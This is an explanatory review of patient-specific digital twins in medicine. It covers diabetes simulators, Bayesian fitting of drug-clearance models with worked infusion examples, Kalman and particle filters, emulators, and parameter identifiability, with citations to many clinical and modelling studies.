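Hybrid models combine physiological equations with machine learning. Sarani Rad, Bitaraf and colleagues found three ways of doing this in digital twins of the heart. Machine learning can estimate the parameters of a mechanistic model, extract features from scans and heart traces to set the model up, or approximate a slow simulator to give results sooner. The approximation can be reliable only within the range of cases that the developers ran through the original simulator.

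*Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a closer combination of a neural network and the minimal model. The network produces curves for G and X, and training penalises it for missing the measured glucose values and for deviating from the model's two equations. Training also estimates p₁, p₂ and p₃ at the same time. When applied to glucose tests, the method estimated insulin sensitivity to be about a thousand times higher in data from healthy people than in data from people with type 2 diabetes.

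A thousandfold gap is hard to believe because direct measurements normally show much smaller ones. Bergman's history suggests a possible cause. Critics had found that the minimal model estimated sensitivity poorly in insulin-resistant patients who released little insulin during the test, so Bergman's team added a drug, and later insulin itself, 20 minutes into the test. A neural network can't make up for a test that provides too little information. In the middle of the test, the network's curve also departed from the solution of the equations, which the researchers took as a sign that the equations fit less well there. The characteristic difficulty with hybrids is that when the data and the physiological equations disagree, the result depends on how heavily the developer weights each.

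The choice of model family differs between specialties. Of the 42 heart studies, 29 used mechanistic models, seven data-driven ones and six hybrids. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management* (Sarani Rad, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 studies, of which 14 used data-driven models, ten hybrids and five mechanistic ones, with some studies counted twice. The difference is probably due to the supply of data, since a glucose sensor gives a reading every few minutes, while a patient may have one heart scan. Sun and colleagues still regard mechanistic models as the standard for automated insulin delivery in type 1 diabetes, where the software has to choose doses as well as forecast.

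### The UVA/Padova simulator

The best-known mechanistic model in diabetes is the type 1 diabetes simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. It represents the stomach, gut, liver and muscles, and the slow absorption of insulin from under the skin. It has 26 free parameters, compared with three in the minimal model.

Each of the simulator's 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) is a list of values for the model's parameters. The developers started with 204 people who did not have diabetes, because these were the only people for whom they had detailed measurements of how glucose moved through the body after a meal. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain that the developers kept the variation between those people and changed some of the averages to suit type 1 diabetes, for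 example by assuming that the liver releases more glucose. They then drew random sets of values from the resulting distribution.

Sun and colleagues list the simulator among representative digital-twin studies, but it uses a cohort of virtual patients, none of which is a copy of a real patient.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the FDA accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing of artificial pancreas control strategies. In April 2008, the agency allowed a human trial of one such strategy based on simulated tests alone. Kovatchev and colleagues stress that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials and doesn't replace them, because an algorithm that does well on virtual patients may still do badly on real ones. Dalla Man and colleagues also point out that the FDA accepted both the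 2008 version and its 2013 successor only for single-meal scenarios. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to a full day.

FDA's decision was reasonable for testing dosing algorithms. An engineer needs to know whether an algorithm stays safe across a wide range of bodies, including unusual ones, and 300 varied virtual patients probably test that better than a few animals. For this test, it doesn't matter whether any particular virtual patient matches a real person.

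### Realistic populations and accurate predictions

This matters a great deal if the simulator will be used to choose a dose for one person. Visentin's thesis, written in the Padova group, gives the clearest evidence. He took 96 glucose traces recorded from 24 people with type 1 diabetes after dinner or breakfast. For each trace, he gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin as the real person, then picked the virtual adult whose glucose curve was closest to the trace.

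With the 2013 version, average glucose was 156.9 mg/dL in the patients and 157.3 in their matches, with similar spreads. Low glucose was harder to reproduce; the matches spent 6.2% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 4.0% for the patients. The 2008 version, the first that the FDA accepted, gave a clinically acceptable match for only 41% of low readings, compared with 86% for the 2013 version.

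These are good results for a population. But Visentin chose each match from 100 curves after seeing the real patient's curve, which is very different from predicting it. The matched virtual patients also differed from the real ones by an average of 18% in body weight and 67% in carbohydrate ratio, although part of the second gap arose because the simulator gives every virtual patient an ideal ratio and real patients often use a poor one. Most tellingly, no single virtual adult could match the same person's curves for both dinner and breakfast.

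One reason is that people change during the day. Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli fitted the model to 47 people with type 1 diabetes and found that insulin sensitivity varied within each person and followed no specific pattern.

A model can be accurate for a population but unhelpful for the individual patients in it. In an invented example, five patients eat the same dinner, and a nurse measures their glucose three hours later.

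| Patient | Actual glucose (mg/dL) | Population average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Tom | 90 | 120 | 90 |
| Ruth | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Omar | 150 | 120 | 180 |
| Jan | 180 | 120 | 150 |

The predictions have exactly the right mean and spread, and the model correctly predicts that one in five patients will have low glucose. But it predicts low glucose for Ruth instead of Ana, so Ruth would eat sugar she doesn't need and Ana would get no warning. The typical error (the root mean square) is 42 mg/dL, the same as guessing 120 for everybody.

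There is a general rule behind this. If the predictions have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ as the real outcomes, and their correlation with those outcomes is ρ, then

mean squared error = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Guessing the average gives a mean squared error of σ², so the model is more accurate only if ρ is above 0.5. In the table, ρ is exactly 0.5. Matching virtual patients to real ones at random would make ρ zero on average and raise the typical error to 60 mg/dL. Even a perfectly realistic simulated population would then predict individual patients less accurately than guessing the average.

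The developer could reduce the typical error to 37 by moving every prediction halfway towards 120. But the lowest prediction would then be 90, so nobody would get a warning, including Ana, whose glucose is dangerously low. The most accurate single predictions for individual patients vary less than the patients' actual values. So a twin should give a range of likely values for each person, and a realistic spread of predictions across a group is poor evidence that any one of them is right.

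To show that a model is accurate for individuals, its developer has to fit it to a patient, record a prediction before the next meal, and compare the prediction's error with that of a simple baseline. The population average is the easiest baseline to beat, and the patient's own average after similar meals is usually harder.

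## Fitting the model to one patient

Usually, only a few of the values in a fitted model come from the patient alone, so the developer should list every value and say whether it was measured in this patient, fitted to this patient's data, or taken from other people.

### Measured, fitted and borrowed inputs

Greppmair, Pesthy and colleagues (2026), in *Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data*, modelled a common intensive-care antibiotic using 923 blood samples from 165 critically ill women. The most important parameter is clearance (CL), the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour:

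CL = 6.25 × (W/56.45)^0.75 × (K/60.35)^0.64 × (P/2.05)^−0.18 × (A/2.5)^0.62 × e^η

W is ideal body weight, K is estimated kidney function, and P and A are the blood levels of procalcitonin (a marker of infection) and albumin (a protein). The last term, η, is the patient's individual deviation from the formula. A woman with the reference value for every variable has an expected clearance of 6.25 litres per hour (L/h), and halving her kidney function lowers that to about 4.0 L/h.

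| Source | Inputs to the piperacillin model |
|---|---|
| Measured in this patient | Body size, kidney function, procalcitonin, albumin, dose |
| Fitted to this patient | Her departures from the expected clearance and from the expected volume of the main compartment the drug enters |
| Borrowed from other people | The 6.25, the exponents, the size of a second compartment, the rate of exchange between the two, the typical error |

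The population that the borrowed values come from matters. The same team had earlier found that existing piperacillin models, most of them built on data from mainly male groups, were systematically biased in women.

A fitted value can also come largely from other people's data. Shelly, Peterson and colleagues fitted a model of the heart and circulation to 17 intensive-care patients (*Accelerating cardiovascular digital twin creation using precomputed virtual populations as Bayesian priors*, 2026). They let 13 parameters vary but had only six measurements per patient, so much of each result came from data on healthy people. When they fitted four patients without that data, the model matched the measurements but gave implausible values for unmeasured quantities, such as the share of blood the heart ejects with each beat.

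### Choosing the data and describing the errors

The data need to help estimate the parameters that matter for the decision. Samples taken during a steady infusion, for example, provide a lot of information about clearance but little about volume. The next section covers parameters that the data can't determine.

The model also takes the patient's state at the start of the recording as an input. Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference*, note that many glucose models assume the patient starts in a steady state, with no meal or insulin in the previous four hours. If the patient had a snack two hours earlier, the software may account for the extra glucose with a wrong estimate of insulin sensitivity.

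The developer also has to write an error model, which describes how far measurements typically fall from the model's predictions. Guo, van Hest and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Predictive Performance of Bayesian Forecasting for Vancomycin Concentration*, used this one for another antibiotic:

measured = predicted × (1 + ε₁) + ε₂

Here ε₁ has a typical size of 20% and ε₂ of 2.4 mg/L, so the typical error is about 4.7 mg/L at a predicted concentration of 20 mg/L and about 2.6 mg/L at 5 mg/L. These errors come from laboratory inaccuracy, sampling times that nurses sometimes record wrongly, and equations that are never quite right. If the developer assumes the errors are smaller than they are, the model will be fitted to noise and the result will look more certain than it is.

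Developers often have little evidence for these numbers. Shelly and colleagues set each error to a quarter of the spread in the healthy population as a stand-in for the true uncertainty.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines what researchers know about people in general with what this patient's data show:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here θ stands for the parameters and y for the patient's measurements.

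- The prior, p(θ), is how plausible each parameter value was before anyone measured the patient. It usually comes from studies of other people.
- The likelihood, p(y | θ), is how probable these measurements would be if the parameters had that value. The developer calculates it from the model and the error model.
- The posterior, p(θ | y), is how plausible each value is after the measurements.

For each possible value, we multiply how plausible it was before we saw the patient's data by how well it predicts those data. We then divide by p(y) so that the results add up to 1.

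### A patient on an infusion

In an invented example, a nurse infuses a drug at 40 mg/h. After a while the body removes the drug as fast as it arrives, and the concentration settles at

concentration = infusion rate / clearance

The typical clearance in the population is 4 L/h, so the model predicts a concentration of 40/4 = 10 mg/L, which is also the target. Clearance varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.30 on the log scale. Pharmacologists use logarithms because clearance can't be negative and differences between people tend to be proportional. A standard deviation of 0.30 means that about two thirds of people have a clearance within a factor of 1.35 of the typical value, or between 3.0 and 5.4 L/h.

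The patient's blood test gives 14 mg/L. The test's error has a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log scale, so about two thirds of readings fall within roughly 16% of the true value. Taken alone, this reading implies a clearance of (40 mg/h)/(14 mg/L) = 2.86 L/h.

On the log scale the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, which makes the posterior a bell curve too. Its centre is a weighted average of theirs, and each weight is one divided by the square of the spread:

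- population: 1/0.30² = 11.1
- patient's reading: 1/0.15² = 44.4

The total is 55.6, so the reading gets 80% of the weight and the population gets 20%.

log clearance = 0.8 × ln(2.86) + 0.2 × ln(4) ≈ 1.117

clearance = e^1.117 ≈ 3.06 L/h

The posterior's spread is 1/√55.6 = 0.134, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.35 to 3.97 L/h. To reach 10 mg/L, the nurse should lower the infusion to 10 × 3.06 = 30.6 mg/h.

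The estimate lies between the population's 4 L/h and the patient's own 2.86 because the high reading probably reflects both slow clearance and a small upward measurement error. Clearances slightly above 2.86 are more common than clearances slightly below it, so among all patients with a reading of 14, the typical true clearance is above 2.86. A less precise blood test would move the estimate closer to 4. With an error of 0.30, the population value and the patient's reading would have equal weight, and the estimate would be 3.38 L/h.

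In the piperacillin study, Greppmair and colleagues predicted a later concentration from patients' characteristics alone with a median error of up to 33.4%. Adding one earlier blood sample reduced that to at most 19.1%. The women kept aside for testing came from the same network of hospitals, so the model may do worse elsewhere. The trials of model-guided dosing discussed later address whether better predictions lead to better outcomes.

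### One best value or the whole posterior

Least squares, one of three common fitting methods, picks the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between measurements and predictions. It uses no prior, so in the example it gives 2.86 L/h. The method works well with plenty of good data, but a single bad reading can produce an absurd dose.

The single best Bayesian estimate is the peak of the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. When the prior and the errors are bell curves, the software finds it by minimising

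Σ (measured − predicted)²/σ² + (θ − θ₀)²/ω²

where σ is the spread of the errors, θ₀ is the population value and ω is the spread in the population. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the population value.

The third way is to describe the whole posterior. The infusion example has an exact formula for this, but most models don't, so the software draws thousands of samples from the posterior instead. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), repeatedly proposes a random change to the parameters and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes values turn up in proportion to their posterior probability.

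| Method | Clearance (L/h) | Rate for 10 mg/L (mg/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Population value, no fitting | 4.00 | 40.0 |
| Least squares | 2.86 | 28.6 |
| Single best Bayesian estimate | 3.06 | 30.6 |
| Whole posterior | 3.06 (2.35 to 3.97) | 30.6, with a likely result of 7.7 to 13.0 mg/L |

The last two rows give the same rate, but only the whole posterior gives the risk. Suppose the drug is toxic above 12 mg/L. At 30.6 mg/h, the patient has about a 9% chance of exceeding that level. A doctor who wanted a 2.5% chance would choose 28.2 mg/h and accept an expected concentration of 9.2 mg/L.

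Some cancer drugs suppress neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. A very deep fall in neutrophils exposes the patient to deadly infections, while no fall at all suggests that the dose is too weak. Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2019) argue in *Bayesian data assimilation to support informed decision-making in individualised chemotherapy* that the doctor needs the probability of each, which a single estimate can't supply. They also show that the most probable parameters don't necessarily give the most probable outcome, because the outcome may respond non-linearly to the parameters.

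Even so, Woodward (2026) writes in *Uncertainty undermines the validity of antimicrobial pharmacodynamics* that dosing advice seldom includes the full posterior, perhaps because of technical barriers.

### Checking the fit

The developer should first check whether the data are surprising. Before the blood test, the combined standard deviation from the population and the error was √(0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.34 on the log scale. A reading of 14 instead of the expected 10 is one standard deviation away, which is unremarkable. A reading of 30 would be more than three standard deviations away, and the nurse should then repeat the test before anyone changes the dose, since the sample may have come from the tube carrying the drug.

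After fitting, the remaining differences between the model and the measurements should be about as large as the error model predicts and should show no pattern. In *A Real‐Time Digital Twin for Human Cardiovascular Applications*, Snijders, Rutten and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to pressure recordings from inside the heart. The fitted curve had the right shape but was too low in every recording, and the gap grew as the pressure rose. Random error wouldn't produce such a consistent gap, so something in the equations or the borrowed values was probably wrong for these patients.

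A close fit on its own is weak evidence that a model is valid. With one parameter and one reading, as in the infusion example, a poor fit would be unlikely. Shelly and colleagues matched their patients' measurements with an average error of 2.89%, but they state that this doesn't validate the twins, because they had fitted the model to those same measurements.

### Updating the model as data arrive

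Without updates, the infusion model is only a personalised digital model. In *Digital twins in precision pharmacotherapy*, Jarab, Al-Qerem and colleagues (2026) take the same view of dosing software.

Bayes' rule makes updating simple in principle, because today's posterior becomes tomorrow's prior. The Kalman filter applies this idea in two repeating steps, which *Simultaneous State and Parameter Estimation Methods* (2025) calls prediction and correction. For a single quantity that may drift between measurements, they are:

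Predict: m stays the same, and P becomes P + Q

Correct: K = P/(P + R), then m becomes m + K(y − m), and P becomes (1 − K)P

In the infusion example, m is the current estimate of log clearance and P is its variance. Q is the variance added for any drift since the last reading, R is the variance of the measurement error, and y is the log clearance that the new reading implies. The gain, K, is the fraction of the difference between y and m that the filter adds to m.

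After the first day, m is 1.117 and P is 0.018. The nurse lowers the rate to 30.6 mg/h, but the patient's kidneys are failing, and the next day's reading is 16 mg/L instead of the expected 10. That reading alone implies a clearance of 1.91 L/h.

| | Clearance treated as fixed (Q = 0) | Clearance may drift (Q = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, K | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| New clearance estimate | 2.48 L/h | 2.18 L/h |
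| New rate for 10 mg/L | 24.8 mg/h | 21.8 mg/h |
| Result if the true clearance is now 1.91 L/h | 13.0 mg/L | 11.4 mg/L |

The filter that allows for drift adapts faster, but its error would be larger if the kidneys were fine and the reading was wrong.

A Kalman filter can combine sources of very different quality. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (2026) uses one to estimate intensive-care patients' laboratory values between blood tests. The developers assumed small errors in laboratory results and large errors in machine-learning predictions, so the estimated curve stays close to the laboratory results when they exist and follows the predictions in between.

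The filter is exact only when the model is linear and the errors follow a bell curve (*State and parameter estimation for a neural model of local field potentials*, 2026). For other models, developers use approximations such as the unscented Kalman filter, which runs a few carefully chosen parameter values through the full equations. Snijders and colleagues used a version of it to estimate how strongly the heart contracts, based on the pressure in its main pumping chamber, and it kept up with the data in real time. They tested it on recordings from 13 patients receiving dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. In 16 of 25 recordings, the estimate correlated strongly with the standard clinical proxy, the fastest rise in pressure during a beat. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.98, so in at least one patient the two tended to move in opposite directions.

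Particle filters can handle strongly non-linear models. Instead of a single estimate and its variance, the software keeps a crowd of virtual copies of the patient, called particles, each with its own parameters and current state. Maier and colleagues describe the cycle:

1. Run every particle forward to the time of the next measurement.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of that measurement. For the first infusion reading of 14 mg/L, a particle with a clearance of 2.9 L/h would gain about 12 times as much weight as one with a clearance of 4.
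3. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, draw a new set in which the heavy ones appear many times and most of the light ones disappear.
4. Shift the new particles slightly at random, so that the copies aren't identical.

Each update takes little computation because the software simulates only the time since the last measurement, but the computation grows with the number of particles. In *A Monte-Carlo planning strategy for medical follow-up optimization* (2024), which simulates follow-up for a blood cancer, adding particles greatly improved the results but sharply increased the running time.

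A particle filter can also fail if none of its starting particles resembles the patient. *Predicting Radiotherapy Patient Outcomes with Real-Time Clinical Data Using Mathematical Modelling* (2024) takes its starting particles from fits to 40 earlier patients, and warns that an unusual new patient would leave a few particles with most of the weight.

Learned models can update without refitting. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, trained a neural network on 140,473 intensive-care stays. Each hour, the network recomputes its summary of the patient's state from the patient's record. It forecasts whether vital signs such as heart rate will cross the training patients' average, which isn't in itself a clinical event. Forecasts that used the later hours had a higher AUC than the network's forecasts from hour six in all 12 comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.15.

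The gain could also arise because a later forecast is closer to the event. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the new hours of data with those of a similar patient, and accuracy fell sharply. The patient's own data therefore mattered, but simply using the patient's last measured value as the forecast, without a model, had about the same advantage over using the other patient's value. In a second database, the network's forecasts were more accurate than that last value in only one of nine comparisons and less accurate in two. Updating the model works, but it may add little to what a nurse can read off the monitor.

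### How fast to forget old data

Every old measurement is useful for fitting the model unless the patient has changed since it was taken. Guo and colleagues tested this on 408 intensive-care patients receiving vancomycin. They fitted the model to between one and seven days of past data and used it to predict the next concentration.

With the usual single best estimate, one day of data gave a median error of −3.4%, and using more days worsened the error to as much as −11.5%. The errors were negative because clearance tended to fall during the stay, so older data made the model overestimate how fast patients were now clearing the drug, risking an overdose in practice.

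Guo and colleagues got better results by fitting one day at a time and using each day's estimate as the centre of the next day's prior. They kept the prior's width the same, so it never became too narrow for the model to respond to a change. The median error then stayed between −3.4% and −5.4% however many days they included. Two days was the best compromise, since the forecasts were considerably more consistent than with one day and almost as accurate.

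Two days may not be right for every patient. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which more vancomycin data improved forecasts for general hospital patients. The right rate of forgetting depends on how quickly the patient is changing, and developers should choose it by testing forecasts on similar patients.

The heart filter had to discount old data within seconds. When Snijders and colleagues ran it, the calculated uncertainty shrank until new data hardly changed the estimate. They solved this by resetting the uncertainty every ten seconds, and ignored the first five seconds after each reset because the estimate was unstable.

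### Fast substitutes for slow simulations

MCMC may need thousands of simulations for each patient, which is impractical if each one takes minutes. One solution is to run the simulations in advance. Shelly and colleagues built a virtual population of 4.86 million parameter sets and stored the model's output for each. For a new patient, the software only has to reweight the stored results by how well they match the measurements. This took less than two seconds, compared with at least 12 hours for ordinary fitting. Building the population took about 78 hours, so the method saves time from the seventh patient onwards. But the software can't find a parameter set that isn't stored. The worst fit was for a patient with an unusually wide gap between the highest and lowest pressures in the artery to the lungs, a pattern that the virtual population hardly covered.

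Another solution is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator. Developers often train one emulator per patient, which is slow. In *Population-level emulation enables fast Bayesian calibration of cardiac digital twins*, Jones, Plappert and colleagues (2026) trained a single emulator across a group of people with a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. They tested this approach on 26 patients, each time training the emulator without the patient being tested. Fitting seven parameters to ten measurements took about a minute with the emulator, compared with 15 hours with the simulator.

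The emulator was faster but somewhat less reliable. Its errors were larger for patients who were less typical of the group. The fitted models' 95% intervals were too narrow, containing only 78.5% of the patients' measurements, so a doctor who relied on them would underestimate the risk.

Simulation-based inference does away with the search for each patient. The developer simulates many virtual patients whose parameters are known, and trains a neural network to work backwards from the simulated measurements to a posterior for the parameters. Hoang and colleagues did this for type 1 diabetes with 5,000 simulated glucose traces, each 22 hours long. Their network estimates eight physiological parameters and nine starting states, and the other parameters keep their population values. They compared it with a single best estimate and with MCMC:

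| Method | Time per patient | Typical error on the fitted day (mg/dL) | Typical error on the next day (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 51 seconds | 17.3 | 23.8 |
| MCMC | 46 minutes | 8.3 | 20.8 |
| Simulation-based inference | 3.4 seconds, after 161 seconds of training | 15.1 | 16.1 |

MCMC fitted the first day best by a wide margin but was clearly worse at predicting the second. Its 95% intervals contained the true parameters only 23% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the neural network. Hoang and colleagues attribute much of this to the MCMC program's assumption of a steady starting state, which was often false. The program adjusted the parameters to compensate, which reproduced the first day closely but gave the wrong parameters for predicting the second.

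The comparison is therefore partly between two assumptions about the starting state, and an MCMC program that estimated the starting state might do much better. The test was also easy for the network because all 50 test patients were simulated from the same equations and parameter range as its training data, whereas real patients don't follow the equations exactly. The training traces also shared one fixed schedule of meals and insulin, so someone who eats at different times would probably need a network trained on more varied schedules.

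## Checking what the patient's data can and cannot determine

A digital twin can match every measurement and still leave the doctor's question open, because very different parameter values may match the data equally well. In the infusion example, one blood test was enough to estimate the patient's clearance at 3.06 L/h. Clearance determines the level that the drug eventually reaches, but the time it takes to get there also depends on V, the volume in which the drug spreads:

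dC/dt = (R − CL × C)/V

At steady state the concentration C isn't changing, so the infusion rate R equals CL × C, where CL is the clearance. The volume of distribution V doesn't affect C at steady state, so a blood test taken then gives no information about V, however accurate the test is.

After a change of dose, the gap between the current level and the new one halves every 0.693 × V/CL hours.

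| | V = 20 L | V = 60 L |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted concentration at 40 mg/h | 13.1 mg/L | 13.1 mg/L |
| Half-life | 4.5 hours | 13.6 hours |
| Time for a dose change to take effect (four half-lives) | 18 hours | 54 hours |

Both twins fit the blood test equally well and give the same dose, 30.6 mg/h, but they give different times for checking whether the dose worked. If the volume is 60 L and the nurse repeats the test after a few hours, the level will still be high, and the doctor may reduce a dose that was already right.

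### Perfect data and real data

A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if even perfect data of the kind collected wouldn't determine its value. It is practically non-identifiable if perfect data would determine its value but the patient's sparse, noisy data don't.

With only steady-state readings, the volume V is structurally non-identifiable. If the nurse then lowers the rate to 30.6 mg/h and takes another sample 12 hours later, the model predicts 10.5 mg/L if V is 20 L and 11.7 mg/L if it is 60 L. Perfect readings would now determine V, so it is structurally identifiable. But the test's 15% error is about 1.6 mg/L at this level, which is larger than the 1.2 mg/L difference between the predictions, so V is still practically non-identifiable.

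Structural problems can also arise when one parameter compensates for another. Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, modelled prostate tumours as a mixture of cells that respond to hormone therapy and cells that resist it. The data were blood levels of PSA, a protein that roughly tracks tumour size. During continuous treatment, the growth of the sensitive cells depends only on the product λ(1 − γ), where λ is their growth rate without the drug and γ is the drug's effect. A growth rate of 0.02 per day with γ = 0.5 therefore gives the same PSA curve as 0.04 per day with γ = 0.75. Blood tests during treatment could not distinguish these two tumours, however many were taken, but during a break from treatment the sensitive cells in the second would multiply at twice the rate.

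*Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (2026) reports that many heart models have a unique solution in theory that cannot be recovered reliably from real measurements. Such models lack practical identifiability. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) points out that this property has no agreed mathematical definition, so it is worth asking developers what test they used.

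### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood shows how far a parameter can move before the fit becomes noticeably worse. The developer fixes the parameter at one value, refits all the other parameters and records the misfit, then repeats this for other values. The data determine the parameter if the misfit rises steeply on both sides of the best value, provide only an upper or a lower limit if it rises on one side, and don't determine the parameter if the misfit hardly changes.

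Suppose the nurse stops the infusion for six hours instead of lowering the rate, and then gets a reading of 5.2 mg/L. The table shows how much the misfit rises above its lowest value. The misfit is the sum that the single best Bayesian estimate minimises, including the penalty for an unusual clearance.

| Volume (L) | Steady-state reading only | With the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.8 |
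| 20 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 0 | 6.9 |

The usual limit for a 95% interval is a rise of 3.84. The first reading alone doesn't rule out any volume, but the two readings together narrow the volume to between about 11 and 42 L. The clearance is refitted at each step because a larger volume can still fit if the clearance is also higher. If the developer kept the clearance at 3.06 L/h, the interval would shrink to about 15 to 29 L and overstate how precisely the volume is known.

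Snijders and colleagues ran this check for their heart filter on simulated pressure recordings in which the true strength of contraction was 0.8. On their scale, a patient needs at least about 0.3 to survive. Without noise, the profile-likelihood interval was 0.77 to 0.86. With noise equal to 20% of the peak pressure, it was 0.28 to 2.13, and at 50% it had no upper limit. The filter's own interval at 20% noise was only 0.792 to 0.804, which they interpreted as possible overconfidence. The comparison may overstate the problem, because the filter's interval contained the true value and the profile calculation averaged the errors over time instead of adding them up, which widens the profile intervals.

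The drawback of profile likelihood is that it requires refitting the model many times. According to *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning*, it usually takes less computation than sampling the whole posterior, but slow models may still need an emulator.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly each parameter affects an output. A common measure is the Sobol index:

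Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | θᵢ]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance in the output Y that is due to parameter θᵢ alone when all the parameters vary over plausible ranges. Developers often fix the parameters that have little influence and fit the rest. They should calculate each parameter's influence on both the measurements and the quantity that matters for the decision. In the infusion example, V does not affect the steady-state reading but strongly affects the waiting time, so a developer who looked only at the reading would fix V and hide the uncertainty in the waiting time.

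A parameter can also strongly affect a model's output without being identifiable. In *Assessing parameter identifiability of a hemodynamics PDE model using spectral surrogates*, Colebank (2025) used noise-free simulated data to study a model of the main artery to the lungs and its left and right branches. The model had nine parameters, describing the stiffness of the vessels and the resistance and elasticity of the smaller vessels beyond them. The pressure in the main artery depended most on the resistances far down the left and right sides, but pressure alone couldn't identify any of the nine parameters. The two resistances affected the pressure in exactly the same way, so a higher value on one side could offset a lower value on the other.

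Adding the cross-sectional area of the two branches to the data hardly helped, but adding the blood flow in each branch made six of the nine parameters identifiable.

### Refitting and simulated patients

A simpler check is to fit the model several times from different starting guesses. Grandits, Gillette and colleagues (2024) did this for one healthy man's heart in *Accurate and Efficient Cardiac Digital Twin from Surface ECGs*. Each fit adjusted the position and timing of 300 points where the heart's conduction system first excites the muscle, until the simulated ECG matched a target. All 20 fits matched the target with correlations above 0.994, but one area of the left ventricle was among the first to activate in one fitted heart and among the last in another. Anyone using these twins to plan treatment for a conduction fault would get different answers from the same ECG.

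If all the refits give the same answer, the software probably isn't stopping at different solutions, but that answer may still be wrong. Developers can check for this with simulated patients. They choose the true parameters, simulate measurements with the same timing and noise as in the clinic, fit the model and compare the estimates with the true values. Grandits and colleagues also had a known answer, because their target ECG came from a more detailed heart model.

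Fitting a model to many patients together doesn't necessarily determine the parameters of any one patient. *A nonparametric approach to practical identifiability of nonlinear mixed effects models* (2025) examines a model of how chemotherapy lowers neutrophil counts. The model's parameters are structurally non-identifiable in a single patient, and the paper uses simulated patients to test whether pooled data can still recover how the parameters vary across the population. Even if they can, a doctor would have a better prior for an individual patient but still wouldn't know that patient's parameter values.

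### The remedies and what they cost

The best remedy is usually a more informative measurement, but taking one often burdens the patient or puts them at risk. Stopping the infusion for six hours helps determine V but could leave the patient undertreated. Measuring a whole waveform may be easier on the patient if the sensor is already in place. Saxton, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of experimental designs & system sloppiness on the personalisation process*, found in simulated data that continuous recordings let developers personalise more parameters of a circulation model than single readings did.

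Sometimes giving a different treatment provides the informative data. Browning and colleagues worked out which treatment schedules' effects a tumour model could predict after being fitted to data from another schedule. In their study, adaptive therapy means treating until PSA has halved, then waiting until it returns to its starting level. Intermittent therapy uses fixed periods on and off the drug.

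| Treatment in the data | Predict no drug | Predict adaptive | Predict intermittent | Predict continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adaptive | Yes | Yes | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Intermittent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous | No | No | No | Yes |

Adaptive therapy aims to keep resistant cells scarce, so the PSA data contain little information about how fast those cells grow, even though their growth rate affects whether the patient relapses. The better the treatment works, the less the doctor learns about what would happen under another one. The result in the intermittent row holds only if the tumour goes through periods with few resistant cells and periods with many, and having many is a serious risk to the patient.

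Another remedy is to fix some parameters at population values. *Personalizing Cancer Models under Data Scarcity via Parameter Decomposition* (2026) personalises only the effect of chemotherapy and gives every patient the same values for the rest. This makes fitting possible with little data but ignores real differences between patients. If we fix V at 40 L, the infusion twin predicts a single waiting time of 36 hours, which looks precise only because we assumed the volume. When Colebank fixed the three parameters for the smaller vessels on the left, pressure data alone were enough to identify the resistances on the right. Any error in the fixed values would then distort the fitted ones.

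Combining parameters is safer, as long as the decision depends only on the combination. The product λ(1 − γ) is enough to predict how sensitive tumour cells grow during continuous treatment, but not how they grow during a break from treatment.

A developer can also rely on the prior. Grandits and colleagues restricted the starting points of the heartbeat to areas where anatomists expect them. With an ordinary ECG, this cut the average error in activation time from about 20 to 15 milliseconds. Using 128 electrodes without the restriction only reduced it to 19, and using both reduced it to 12. Prior knowledge helped more than extra data here, but the restriction largely matched how the target heart had been built, and a patient with abnormal electrical conduction might not fit it. If a parameter's posterior is about as wide as its prior, its estimate comes almost entirely from knowledge of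 other people.

The last remedy is to report a range. It doesn't require any new assumptions, but the range may be too wide to help the doctor choose.

### When the equations are wrong

All these checks assume that some set of parameter values would make the model correct. If the equations are wrong, fitting finds the values that best compensate for the error, which statisticians call pseudo-true values.

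In *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*, Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) showed that a model that fits its data well can still fail badly when predicting a drug's effect. They simulated a human heart cell with one published model, added noise, and fitted eight parameters of a closely related model to the noisy data. The fit at 60 beats per minute was excellent, and the fitted model also predicted the cell's behaviour at 120. They then simulated a drug that blocks 75% of a potassium current. The drug slightly prolonged the electrical signal in the original cell, but the fitted cell did not return to its resting state.

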